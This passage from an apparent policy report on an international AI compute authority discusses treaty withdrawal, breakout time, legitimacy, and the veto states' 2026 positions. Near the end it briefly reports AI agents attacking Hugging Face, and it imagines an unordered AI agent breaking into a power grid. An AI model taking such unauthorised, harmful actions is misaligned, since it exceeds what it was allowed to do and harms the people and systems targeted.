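| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months | Nobody |
| New START (2010) | Three months | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | One year, after the first three years | United States, twice |

Finke gives the notice period for withdrawing from the NPT as six months, but Article X of the treaty requires three. North Korea's withdrawal is still in dispute, and the United States considers it in violation of the treaty.

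A cautious government can be more willing to join an agreement if it has the right to leave. Suppose it values the race at 70 and thinks an agreement is equally likely to be worth 80 or 40. If it could not leave, the agreement would be worth 60 on average, and it would refuse. If it could return to a race worth 64 when the agreement turned out badly, the agreement would be worth 72 on average, and it would join. But its rival could leave too, perhaps at a much worse moment.

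Finke recommends a withdrawal clause mainly because a country outside the agreement might catch up. If no such country existed, he would leave the clause out. Without it, the agreement would probably lose its most important members. Governments are still changing their minds about how dangerous and how valuable AI is, and a veto state would want to be able to leave if its assessment changed.

Finke recommends a notice period of four months. He imagines that a country outside the agreement has obtained enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and has started to build a data centre for them. The members need enough warning to stay ahead. The fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site allows 12 months for construction, but builders have completed one frontier data centre in about four, and Finke uses the shorter time. His notice period is longer than those in only 28 per cent of a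 sample of 86 international agreements. It would need to be shorter if construction became faster, and could be longer if members could reliably monitor construction in other countries.

### How New START ended

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, ended without either country using its withdrawal clause. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads. On-site inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia accused the United States of breaking the treaty and suspended its own participation, but said it would respect the limits. The United States responded by withholding some of its own data. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries had used in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

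The American countermeasures were a lawful response to the suspension, but they did not bring Russia back, and they left both sides with less information. The limits lasted almost six years without inspections, partly because satellites can count missile silos, bombers and submarines. A cap on AI training, which satellites cannot check, could hardly last that long without monitors.

The expiry date also made the treaty easy to end, because it lapsed when the two governments failed to replace it and neither had to take the blame for withdrawing. Finke's proposed agreement has a similar weakness. If members could not agree within five years on conditions for raising the compute limit, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

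New START lasted the full 15 years its terms allowed and ended during Russia's war in Ukraine, so it does not prove that great powers cannot keep agreements. But it does show that the threat of a treaty's collapse cannot hold the parties to it once they no longer care enough to save it.

### Breakout time

The other members' safety depends less on the wording of the exit clause than on breakout time, the time a departing state needs to regain what the agreement denied it. The American consultants of 1946 wanted about a year between the seizure of an atomic plant and a serious threat. Breakout could be much faster with AI.

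Finke's four months come from the time it takes an outsider to build a data centre, but a departing member might already have one. If an agreement limited training but let companies keep their chips for other work, the government could assign those chips to a new training run. The calculations of Scher and colleagues imply a rate of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for each H100-equivalent. At that rate, Colossus 2, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, would pass MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 15 minutes and reach 10<sup>27</sup>, a thousand times the limit, in about 11 days. Huawei's site at Horinger would take almost five months to reach 10<sup>27</sup>. A real training run could easily take two or three times as long, because chips rarely work at full speed, but the gap between the two sites would remain.

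A notice period would help China only if the United States obeyed the limits until the period ended. China could use the four months to link its data centres or finish new ones, but it could not make up the difference in chips. A secret violator would give no notice, so the other states would have only the time between detecting the violation and the end of the training run to respond.

An agreement could lengthen breakout time by limiting more than training.

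| What the agreement limits | What a departing state must do | Likely breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Assign existing chips to a new run | Weeks at the largest American sites |
| The number of large data centres | Build new ones and equip them | About 4 to 12 months |
| Chips without locks | Make new chips, or break the locks | Months with suitable chip factories, probably years without them |

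Each step down the table gives the other members more warning, but costs companies more while the agreement lasts. Also, if one state secretly broke its locks, the members that had complied might need months to unlock their own chips. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie expect agreements that only verify what chips are doing to be more stable than those that lock them. If everyone can restart quickly, the first state to leave gains little. But all the unrestricted chips could then be used at once, in a faster race than the one the agreement had stopped.

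Equal freedom to restart would suit two states with similar amounts of compute. At present it would suit the United States much better, which could return to the race with far more chips than China. China would therefore have good reason to ask for limits on hardware as well as training. American officials would see the spare hardware as insurance against Chinese cheating, and a longer notice period would not settle that dispute.

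Inspectors could warn either government if the other was preparing to leave, and limits on hardware could give the remaining government several months to respond. Neither measure would force the departing state to stay. If the only sanction against a great power is the end of the deal, the authority may have little control over it.

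## Whether other states would regard the authority as legitimate

An authority that could not hold a great power to its promises would also struggle to force some 190 other countries to cooperate. It would need them to register their chips, stop smugglers and admit inspectors. Many would do this willingly only if they thought the authority had a right to require it, and the terms that attract the United States or China could make them doubt that right.

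### What legitimacy means

The kind of legitimacy that matters for compliance is the belief of the governed that an institution has a right to be obeyed. The political scientist Ian Hurd, in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, distinguishes it from fear of punishment and self-interest as a reason for following rules. Rulers who rely on fear alone have to spend heavily on surveillance, and their subjects disobey when nobody is looking. An authority over compute would have this problem with small clusters of chips, which are hard for inspectors to detect. A government might be more likely to report a hidden cluster on its territory if it thought the rules were fair than if it resented them.

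Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish between whether people believe an institution has the right to rule and whether it has that right, because a widespread belief can be wrong. Beliefs about a compute authority's legitimacy help to predict how other governments would respond to it, but they do not settle whether those governments ought to support it.

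Buchanan and Keohane propose judging whether an institution deserves support by a set of criteria, which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree. They reject several simpler tests. The consent of governments is not enough, because many governments violate their own citizens' rights, and a weak country may have no realistic alternative to joining. Requiring every government to consent would let any dictator block a valuable institution. Global democracy can't be a requirement either, because no global electorate exists. The table applies their criteria to the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI, under which the United States and China would form the governing council.

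| Criterion | Question | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Do democracies that respect rights continue to agree to it? | Countries choose whether to join, but the council alone can amend the terms |
| Minimal moral acceptability | Does it avoid persistent violations of basic human rights? | Depends on how the council uses its powers, which include recommending military strikes |
| Comparative benefit | Does it provide something that no feasible alternative would? | Yes, if it stops a dangerous race |
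| Integrity | Does it follow its own rules and pursue its stated goals? | Either council member could block an inspection of itself |
| Openness | Can outsiders learn what it does and challenge its aims? | The technical body passes what it learns to the United States and China |

The draft does best on the benefit criterion. Buchanan and Keohane allow that an institution with serious faults may still deserve support if the alternative is bad enough. Someone who expects uncontrolled AI to cause a catastrophe could therefore accept a very unequal council, but a government that doubts the danger would mostly see the inequality.

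### Why powerful states care what others think

The Security Council can give orders to every UN member, but it has few ways of making them obey. It relies on other governments to supply troops and apply sanctions. According to *The UN Security Council and the International Rule of Law* (Hurd, 2014), they do so more readily if they accept its authority. That acceptance is most useful to the five veto states. *UN Security Council* (Hurd, 2016) argues that the Council amplifies their power by helping them govern the world in ways that would be harder without it. To win this acceptance, the great powers of 1945 put their draft of the Charter to a conference of all the founding members and gave the Council six seats without a veto.

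Sanctions on Libya showed that states with a veto can lose other states' compliance. In 1992 the UN Security Council banned flights to and from Libya, which had refused to hand over two men suspected of bombing an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya argued that a treaty on air terrorism entitled it to deal with the suspects itself. The United States and Britain could veto any attempt to lift the ban. But in June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity decided that its members would stop observing the ban from September unless the two governments accepted a trial in a neutral country. In August they agreed to a trial in the Netherlands under Scottish law.

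Hurd treats the case as evidence that Libya had undermined the sanctions' legitimacy. Wong (2008), reviewing Hurd's book *After Anarchy*, was not convinced, because support for economic sanctions tends to weaken over time anyway. The objection is fair, and Hurd concedes that nobody can measure legitimacy directly. African governments also had trade and good relations with Libya to consider. Whatever those governments' motives, two states with vetoes had the legal power to keep the ban but could not make other countries apply it.

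### How a veto state can bargain too hard

A veto state would probably ask for exemptions from inspection, a veto inside the authority, or a council that it shared only with its main rival. Any of these would leave other countries following rules that the states making them could avoid. Other countries would find the council's power to amend the agreement especially hard to accept. Under MIRI's draft, the council could impose new rules on every other country's computing industry without that country's consent. The United States refused to accept the same kind of risk over seabed mining in 1982.

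A veto state can end up worse off by winning an exemption for itself. Suppose a deal is worth 90 to the United States if third countries cooperate and 50 if they do not, and the chance that they cooperate is 80 per cent. The deal is then worth 82 on average. Suppose American negotiators then win an exemption that adds 5 to both values, but third countries resent it and the chance that they cooperate falls to 60 per cent. The deal is now worth 79 on average. The exemption would be worth having only if it lowered the chance of cooperation by less, or if the deal's value to the United States depended little on cooperation.

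### Unequal duties under the nuclear treaties

For more than half a century, the Non-Proliferation Treaty has tested whether countries will keep to an unequal bargain. Many members without nuclear weapons think the five recognised nuclear powers have kept their bombs and neglected the disarmament talks they promised in return. In October 2023 Malaysia's representative complained that the nuclear powers constantly deferred the treaty's "grand bargain" for the sake of strategic stability among themselves, according to the United Nations' *Entrenched Belief in Nuclear Deterrence as Defence Keeps Fear of Annihilation Alive*.

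In July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a separate treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for everyone. It took effect in January 2021 and has 75 parties. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted its first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. No government has given up a warhead because of the treaty, though campaigners credited the conference with some influence on a new British inquiry into the veterans of nuclear tests and on a broader French compensation law.

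The ban treaty has not led any of its parties to leave the NPT either. Countries at the ban treaty's first review conference described the two treaties as complementary, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. Countries without nuclear weapons gain a good deal from the NPT even if they think it unfair, because it also restrains their neighbours.

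The NPT's members hold a review conference roughly every five years but have not agreed on a final document since 2010, as Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) notes. The 2026 conference failed on 22 May, after four weeks. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime". Russia's foreign ministry said it did not regard the outcome as a tragedy, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti.

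The immediate causes of these failures were specific disputes rather than a revolt against unequal duties. In 2026 the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons, and Iran refused it, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that each meeting deadlocked over a single regional issue.

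Inequality still affected what the conferences could agree to say. At the 2026 talks, negotiators removed a direct call for the United States and Russia to begin work on a successor to New START, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Iran, which had its own reasons for shifting the blame, warned that the treaty was at risk without real disarmament, as Outlook India's *UN Nuclear Treaty Conference Ends Without Consensus Amid US-Iran Clash* reported. The record suggests that an unequal treaty can last a long time if its ordinary members benefit from it. But they become reluctant to accept further duties, which is a serious weakness for a compute agreement that would need frequent revision.

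### Laws made by the Security Council

In April 2004 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every country to pass laws to prevent terrorists and other private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments normally take on such duties by signing a treaty, but here the Council's fifteen members imposed them on all countries. The Council had done something similar in 2001, when Resolution 1373 required all states to make financing terrorism a crime.

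Several countries objected during a public debate before the vote. India worried that the Council was taking over the work of a legislature and upsetting its balance with the General Assembly. Pakistan, then a member of the Council, thought that a body in which five nuclear powers held vetoes was poorly suited to making such rules for others. The sponsors consulted widely, confined the resolution to private groups and stated that it did not change states' duties under the existing weapons treaties. Pakistan then voted in favour.

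Compliance has been better than the complaints suggested. More than 180 governments have sent the Council at least one report on their laws, though a report does not prove that anyone enforces them. Almost every government wants to keep such weapons from terrorists, so the resolution required little that states opposed. It also did not limit the five veto states' own arsenals. A resolution that required every country to register its AI chips might succeed in the same way, but one that exempted American and Chinese training runs and capped everyone else's would require other countries to give up much more.

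The General Assembly now holds veto states modestly accountable by debating each veto within ten working days, under a rule it adopted without a vote in April 2022. The first debate took place that June, after Russia and China vetoed new sanctions on North Korea. The Assembly cannot overturn a veto, and the state that cast it does not have to attend. Two years later, Russia still vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. The rule constrains veto states so little that the United States co-sponsored it, and a compute authority could adopt a similar rule for votes in its own council.

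### Who has had a say over AI

Most countries have had no part in making rules for AI. A UN advisory body reported in September 2024 that 118 of the 193 member states, most of them in the global South, had taken part in none of seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance. Seven countries, all members of the G7 group of rich democracies, had taken part in all seven. (Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, relays the finding but gives the impression that only seven countries had taken part in any. The figures leave 68 that had joined some of them.)

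The finding measures who signed declarations and joined discussions, which is a fairly rough guide to influence, but it helps explain why developing countries want to join at the start. When the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue on AI in 2025, Iraq's delegate, speaking for a large group of developing countries, demanded their full inclusion in shaping the rules, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The Irish Times' *A global scheme for AI* reported that in September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister proposed exploring a UN convention on AI safeguards, to be agreed through "an inclusive process".

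Veto states can also use this resentment against each other. Hurd has called legitimacy a tool of both the powerful and those who resist them, according to Diplomatic Courier's *The UN Legitimacy Series, Part IV* (2011). In November 2026 a General Assembly committee adopted a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The text warns against letting a handful of companies and states monopolise AI, according to another Russian paper, Vedomosti, and it does not cover military uses. Brazil, Egypt, India and China voted for it, according to the news site Nakanune. Russia has little AI compute to share. The 99 countries that voted against or abstained may have distrusted the sponsor as much as the text, so the vote is a poor measure of how many would accept an American-Chinese authority.

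### Capture and repression

Some people fear that an authority over AI compute would have too much power. One danger is that a few governments, companies or officials would capture it and use it for their own ends. Buchanan and Keohane cite research showing that the International Monetary Fund relaxed its lending rules in the 1990s for countries with powerful patrons. A compute authority could likewise overlook an ally's unregistered data centre. Large companies might also welcome licensing rules that smaller competitors could not afford to meet.

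Ordinary corruption is possible too. During the 1990s the UN let Iraq sell oil under supervision to pay for food. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil under the programme, and more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's government and its associates. Investigators also found that the UN had not followed its own oversight procedures. Permits for AI training could be worth as much as oil contracts, and very few outsiders could check whether an official had granted one properly.

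Repression is a more serious risk. With a register, a government would know who held computing power within its borders, and with licensing it could refuse that power to an opposition group or an independent newspaper. The sealed processors that Petrie and colleagues propose could enforce almost any rule, and publishing their design would not stop governments from later agreeing on a repressive rule.

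The Security Council's Resolution 1373 required states to act against terrorism but did not define it. Human Rights Watch counted more than 140 countries that passed or revised counterterrorism laws in the decade after September 2001. Many of these laws were broad enough to use against peaceful opponents. Some of those governments would have passed such laws anyway, but the resolution let them present the laws as a duty to the UN. Governments could use a resolution on "dangerous AI" in the same way, since that term would be at least as easy to interpret too broadly.

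The Council has also punished individuals without a hearing. After it put the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi on a list of suspected supporters of terrorism, the European Union froze his assets. In 2008 the European Court of Justice found that Kadi had received no reasons and no chance to defend himself, and it annulled the freeze. The Council created an ombudsperson the next year to review requests to leave the list, partly because courts in friendly countries would not enforce its orders. A compute authority could avoid a similar dispute by giving companies a right of appeal before it began cancelling licences.

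American politicians raise a different objection, that a world authority would not answer to voters. President Trump told the UN in 2018 that the United States would never surrender its sovereignty to an "unelected, unaccountable, global bureaucracy", and in September 2026 he opposed any "globalist scheme of control" over AI. American voters could not dismiss a Director-General who closed a data centre for no good reason, though they can punish a president who does so.

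Buchanan and Keohane reply that democratic governments tend to neglect people outside their borders, and that a good international institution can correct this. Their reply is persuasive where the harm crosses borders. Kenyans, for example, have no vote on whether an American company should build an AI system that might cause a disaster in Kenya. But Buchanan and Keohane also presume that an institution needs the continuing consent of democracies, so they could not easily defend an authority that American voters had firmly rejected.

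Under MIRI's draft, the objection would apply less to Americans than to almost anyone else, because they could vote out the government that held their veto on the council. Voters in India or Brazil would have no such control over the people making rules for their countries.

### What could reassure other countries

Supporters of an authority can answer that each country would agree to the rules by joining the treaty. Such consent is a better basis for legitimacy than an order from the Security Council. It is weaker if countries that stay out lose access to advanced chips, as Belfield proposes, because a poor country would then have little choice. A treaty could make consent more meaningful by letting members reject later amendments, though the rules would then differ between countries.

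Sharing the benefits of AI would give other countries a reason to cooperate even if they disliked the council. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced a Global Fund for AI and a network for training and technical help in July 2026. A compute authority could go further. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a leading developer could place a model on sealed chips in another country. The host country could use the model privately and nobody could withdraw it, but the host could not copy it or remove its safeguards. Until such chips exist, the authority could more simply reserve some computing time for members without large data centres. Experience with the NPT suggests that the treaty should fix the amount and the dates, because other members will remember a vague promise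 for decades.

A sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless members renew it, would address the fear that emergency privileges might become permanent. Buchanan and Keohane suggest members could periodically reaffirm a treaty to show they still consent. The NPT had an initial term of 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, in return for promises on disarmament and a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Countries without nuclear weapons gave up their best chance to bargain again, and the 2015 NPT conference failed over the Middle East resolution.

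Expiry dates can also be dangerous, because Russia used them to shut down two UN monitoring bodies. A compute treaty could therefore let the special privileges expire while the inspections continued. For example, the American-Chinese council might lose its sole power over amendments after ten years unless two thirds of the members renewed that power. Washington and Beijing would dislike this, but they would know the date before they signed and could leave the treaty if the vote went against them.

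Publishing the authority's findings would help outsiders judge whether it treated countries alike. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds such information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car, and they think people may reasonably assume the worst. Inspectors could publish how many sites they had visited, how often each government had refused them and whether declared totals matched what they found, without revealing model weights or security weaknesses. The case for publicity is weaker for negotiations, because diplomats who bargain in public tend to take harder positions.

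### Whether two states need anyone's approval

The United States and China could argue that they do not need wide approval. They hold most of the world's AI compute, and if they limited only their own training, other countries would have no new rules to follow and would share in any gain in safety. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I, which limited their missiles, without asking other countries to approve it. The nuclear powers have also put up with complaints about the NPT for decades, and ignoring the treaty banning nuclear weapons has done them little harm.

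The case for wider approval grows stronger over time. If algorithms improve threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a training run that now needs all of Colossus 2 would need only about 41,000 H100-equivalents three years later. At 2025 prices these would cost around $1.3 billion, which dozens of governments could afford. The two powers would then depend on other countries to report chips, close smuggling routes and accept inspectors. They would already depend on Taiwan and the Netherlands to control the supply chain.

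The states with a veto could try to force the rest to comply by withholding chips or threatening sanctions. This might work against a few isolated countries, but it would be expensive against many, and each new hidden cluster would require more surveillance. Even friendly governments might lose interest in enforcing rules they had no part in making, as African governments did with the flight ban on Libya.

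How much approval the authority needs depends largely on what it does. The United States and China could agree to a temporary cap on their own largest training runs without other countries' approval. A worldwide register would need most countries to cooperate, and the power to license or shut down computing on those countries' territory would need far more trust. If the two governments began alone and planned to extend the rules later, they would do better to offer other countries a share in the decisions at the start, before needing their help.

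## Where the five veto states stand in late 2026

All five veto states set out their positions on AI in the Security Council on 23 September 2026, at a meeting called by France. The meeting was a briefing, so the Council did not vote. The Council had discussed AI several times since 2023, but it had never held a meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable systems and the risk of people losing control of them, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

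The five governments meant different things by international cooperation. Some offered little more than talks about the danger, while others wanted common standards, such as shared tests for new models. An authority over AI compute would go further, requiring each government to give others some power over machines on its own territory, which none of the five has publicly endorsed.

| Veto state | Talks about the dangers | Common standards | An authority over its own AI compute |
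|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Accepts them, and has begun a separate dialogue with China | Would share good practice but opposes global rules | Rejects it |
| China | Supports them, especially in the UN | Supports them, if states agree by consensus | Has not endorsed it |
| Russia | Supports them between governments | Wants each state to decide its own controls | Has not endorsed it |
| France | Supports them | Supports rules agreed in the UN | Has not endorsed it |
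| United Kingdom | Supports them | Wants governments to make companies safer and more open | Has not endorsed it |

### The American refusal

President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that he opposed any global scheme to control AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, repeated this in the Security Council the next day and said that a "global regulator" would not secure a prosperous future, MeriTalk reported. Kratsios did want international meetings to share best practices and help governments build their own expertise, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He had already told the Council in September 2025 that the UN would not dictate American policy, as the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* recounts, so the refusal predates this year's French meeting.

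Trump justified it by mocking warnings that AI could "kill us all" and saying the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that week, reporters asked Trump about working more closely with China. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he replied, according to The Irish Times. A leader who thinks the danger is small and victory likely will refuse almost any limit. Better rules on voting or inspection would not change his mind, but a serious accident or a Chinese model that clearly overtook the American ones might.

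The US administration has opposed even very weak UN bodies. In August 2025 it let the General Assembly create, by consensus, a scientific panel on AI that can write reports but cannot inspect anything. But when the Assembly voted to approve the 40-member panel in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026).

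American policy was different under President Biden. The United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024, as Mills notes, and Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report very large training runs and clusters of chips to the government, which was the beginning of a national register. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Another president could restore it, but it required companies to report only to the US government and gave foreign inspectors no role.

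### The hotline with China

Xi's visit produced one agreement on AI. The United States and China will exchange views on its risks and benefits, with the next round due in November, and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House and China's State Council published nearly identical descriptions of the agreement, both reprinted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American text uses the term "super intelligence", which Trump had just adopted. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but the Chinese text still used "AI".

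When they announced the channel, neither government explained what counted as an incident, how the channel would work or which agencies would use it, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. Trump said he and Xi had spent little of their time on AI, and most of that discussing the new name.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed the channel and seemed to want more from it. Ion (2026) reported in *Nou acord între SUA și China pentru inteligența artificială* that he said the two leading AI powers should move from secrecy to greater openness. Like the hotline of 1963, the channel limits nothing and gives neither side an advantage, but it could prevent a disaster. If an AI agent run by a Chinese company broke into an American power grid, Beijing could quickly explain that nobody had ordered the attack. But Washington would have no right to examine the company's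 records, so it would have to decide whether to believe the explanation. A few such incidents might persuade both governments that they needed a way to check each other's explanations.

### Approval in Washington

A president who wanted a compute treaty would need the consent of two thirds of the senators present. If all 100 voted, 34 could defeat it.

The Senate's rejection of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows how hard ratification can be. President Clinton signed the treaty in 1996. It banned all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests that the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty had allowed, and provided for a worldwide sensor network and on-site inspections. The United States had carried out about half of all nuclear tests, so a ban would have preserved its advantage in test data. The Senate nevertheless rejected the treaty on 13 October 1999, with 48 votes for and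 51 against, when 67 were needed to approve it.

Opponents argued that the sensors could miss very small explosions, and that the United States might one day need tests to make sure its warheads worked. Party politics also played a large part. Republican leaders went ahead with the vote although 62 senators had signed a letter asking to postpone it, and only four Republicans voted for the treaty. Opponents of a compute treaty could similarly argue that monitors may miss small clusters of chips, and that the country might need a more powerful model to defend its networks.

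The United States had stopped testing in 1992 and kept to its moratorium after the Senate vote. An American government may therefore observe a limit that the Senate will not approve, but other countries then have no right to inspect and no promise that the limit will last.

Presidents have won Senate votes on arms control treaties by making concessions. The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010, after President Obama had promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain nuclear weapons. It approved the Chemical Weapons Convention with 28 conditions, some of which weakened inspection. In return for approving a compute treaty, senators might ask for more spending on military AI, which could leave the Pentagon with many of the chips that inspectors were not allowed to see.

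Approval can also be slow. The United States signed its additional protocol with the IAEA in June 1998. Although the protocol let the government exclude anything that affected national security, the Senate did not approve it until 2004, and it took effect only in January 2009. If the computing used to train frontier models kept doubling every six months, it would double about 21 times over ten and a half years.

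A president could avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote by asking both houses of Congress for simple majorities, as President Nixon did in 1972 for the SALT I limits on missiles. The president can set up a hotline without Congress, but a 1961 law requires a treaty or an act of Congress before the government agrees to limit American armaments in a militarily significant way. Lawyers could dispute whether a commercial data centre is an armament. Congress would probably have to legislate in any case, to give inspectors a right of entry and to penalise companies that lied to them.

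### Searching a private data centre

The Constitution would limit those inspectors too. The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches, and in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) the Supreme Court refused to let an international agreement override constitutional rights.

The US Supreme Court ruled in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that federal safety inspectors generally need a warrant if an employer refuses to let them in. They can get one without suspecting that employer of anything, provided they choose workplaces under a neutral plan. Routine monitoring of every data centre above a certain size could meet this standard fairly easily. A challenge inspection, which singles out one building, would be harder to justify, as it is under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

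Congress could avoid some of these disputes by licensing large data centres and making inspection a condition of the licence, much as it does for nuclear plants. The Court has also allowed warrantless inspections in a few closely regulated industries, including mining and gun dealing, but it has been reluctant to add to the list and refused to include hotels in 2015.

If the US government forced a company to admit foreign inspectors and one of them stole its model weights, the company might demand many billions of dollars in compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court recognised that trade secrets can be property, which the government may not take without paying for it.

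These obstacles would shrink if the owners agreed to inspection, so the attitude of a handful of companies matters legally as well as politically. A company can consent to a search, and the president can open the government's own computers to inspectors.

### What the companies and the public want

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI addressed the Security Council in September. Amodei came closer to proposing an inspectorate. He called for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and for systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments. He also proposed common tests and a way to notify other countries of serious incidents. Altman focused on common standards for measuring AI abilities and risks, and said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that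 they could keep them safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, Altman also said that OpenAI had once slowed its development on its own because of safety concerns, and Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary. He added that the problem was too big for any single company. In the reported parts of their speeches, neither offered to let foreign inspectors into a data centre.

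Anthropic and OpenAI may not be able to make that offer alone, because they do much of their work on machines that belong to other companies. Those companies would have to open their buildings to inspectors, and many of their customers train no frontier models and would gain nothing from an inspection.

OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Its head, Clément Delangue, told the Council that the greater danger was unequal access to powerful AI. He suggested forcing companies to share complete records of what their agents did. This would help outsiders investigate an accident, but it would not show how much computing power anyone was using.

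Gallup found in 2025 that 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety even if this slowed development. But people who support American rules may not want Chinese engineers inspecting data centres in Texas. Even public support for international control might not be enough, since the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999 although about four in five Americans told pollsters that they supported it.

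### China's support for the UN

China's position sounds far more favourable. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Council in September to form a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". China had also welcomed the UN's scientific panel and yearly dialogue on AI. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Ma (2025) called them an important platform for cooperation.

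A framework that requires consensus gives every member a veto, so China could block a rule on inspection as easily as the United States could. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, also calls for countries to respect one another's sovereignty when they supply AI products and services abroad.

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Mills describes it as a place to coordinate policy and help countries, particularly in the global South, build up their AI abilities. These functions resemble the IAEA's technical help, but Mills mentions no power to inspect, so China could host the organization without opening its data centres to inspectors.

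China has let inspectors into some chemical and nuclear sites, but its security officials seem to be growing less open to foreign access when it comes to AI. In an article published on 13 September 2026, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin warned that foreign intelligence agencies could use AI for large-scale spying and attacks on important infrastructure, according to Tiền Phong's *Hội đồng Bảo an Liên Hợp Quốc sắp họp về AI*. He also worried that Chinese people might leak sensitive information by using foreign models. Given these concerns, his ministry would probably object to letting foreign engineers into Chinese data centers.

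Chen also called for closer state supervision of AI. This could help an authority, because a government that knows what its companies are running can declare it more accurately, though the declaration would still need checking.

Chinese officials have also hinted at what they would want in return for accepting international control. Fu criticised Pax Silica, an American-led effort to make chip supplies less dependent on China, and said every country should be free to choose its AI technology. After Amodei and other Western executives called for tighter limits on chip sales, a foreign ministry spokesman said that "malicious competition" made it harder for countries to manage AI together. China would therefore probably ask for access to better chips before it accepted limits on their use. Washington would find this difficult to grant, because its export controls help to maintain the American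 lead.

China risks little by supporting governance while the United States refuses to negotiate. Its support may still be sincere, since China has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute and so has good reason to want limits on the leader. An offer to let foreign engineers test monitoring equipment in one Chinese data centre would be better evidence of sincerity than another speech. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, but Fu's speech that week contradicts his claim about China.

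Approval in Beijing would be simpler than in Washington. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress formally decides whether to ratify important treaties, but it follows the Communist Party's leaders. A 2021 law forbids organisations in China to give data stored in the country to foreign courts or police without official permission, and the leadership could grant that permission or change the law. Other governments might welcome quick approval, but they would have to rely more on the inspectors, because no opposition party or independent court in China would be likely to expose a secret breach.

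### Russia's resolution

Russia's deputy ambassador told the Council in September that people must keep control of AI, but that each state should decide for itself what controls this required. He wanted any dialogue to be between governments and by consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

The resolution that Russia took through a General Assembly committee two months later follows the same approach. Its title refers to support for the UN's scientific panel and its dialogue on AI, and its co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea, according to the news site 72news. The vote was 79 in favour and 57 against, with 47 abstentions, according to a UN press release reported in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russian reports give 42 abstentions, but the UN's figure is the better one to use. The full Assembly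 was due to vote in December.

The resolution affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss the civilian uses of AI. It also calls for wider access to the technology for developing countries, according to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). None of these accounts mentions inspectors, limits on training or a register of chips, so a vote for the resolution was no sign that a government would accept control of its own compute.

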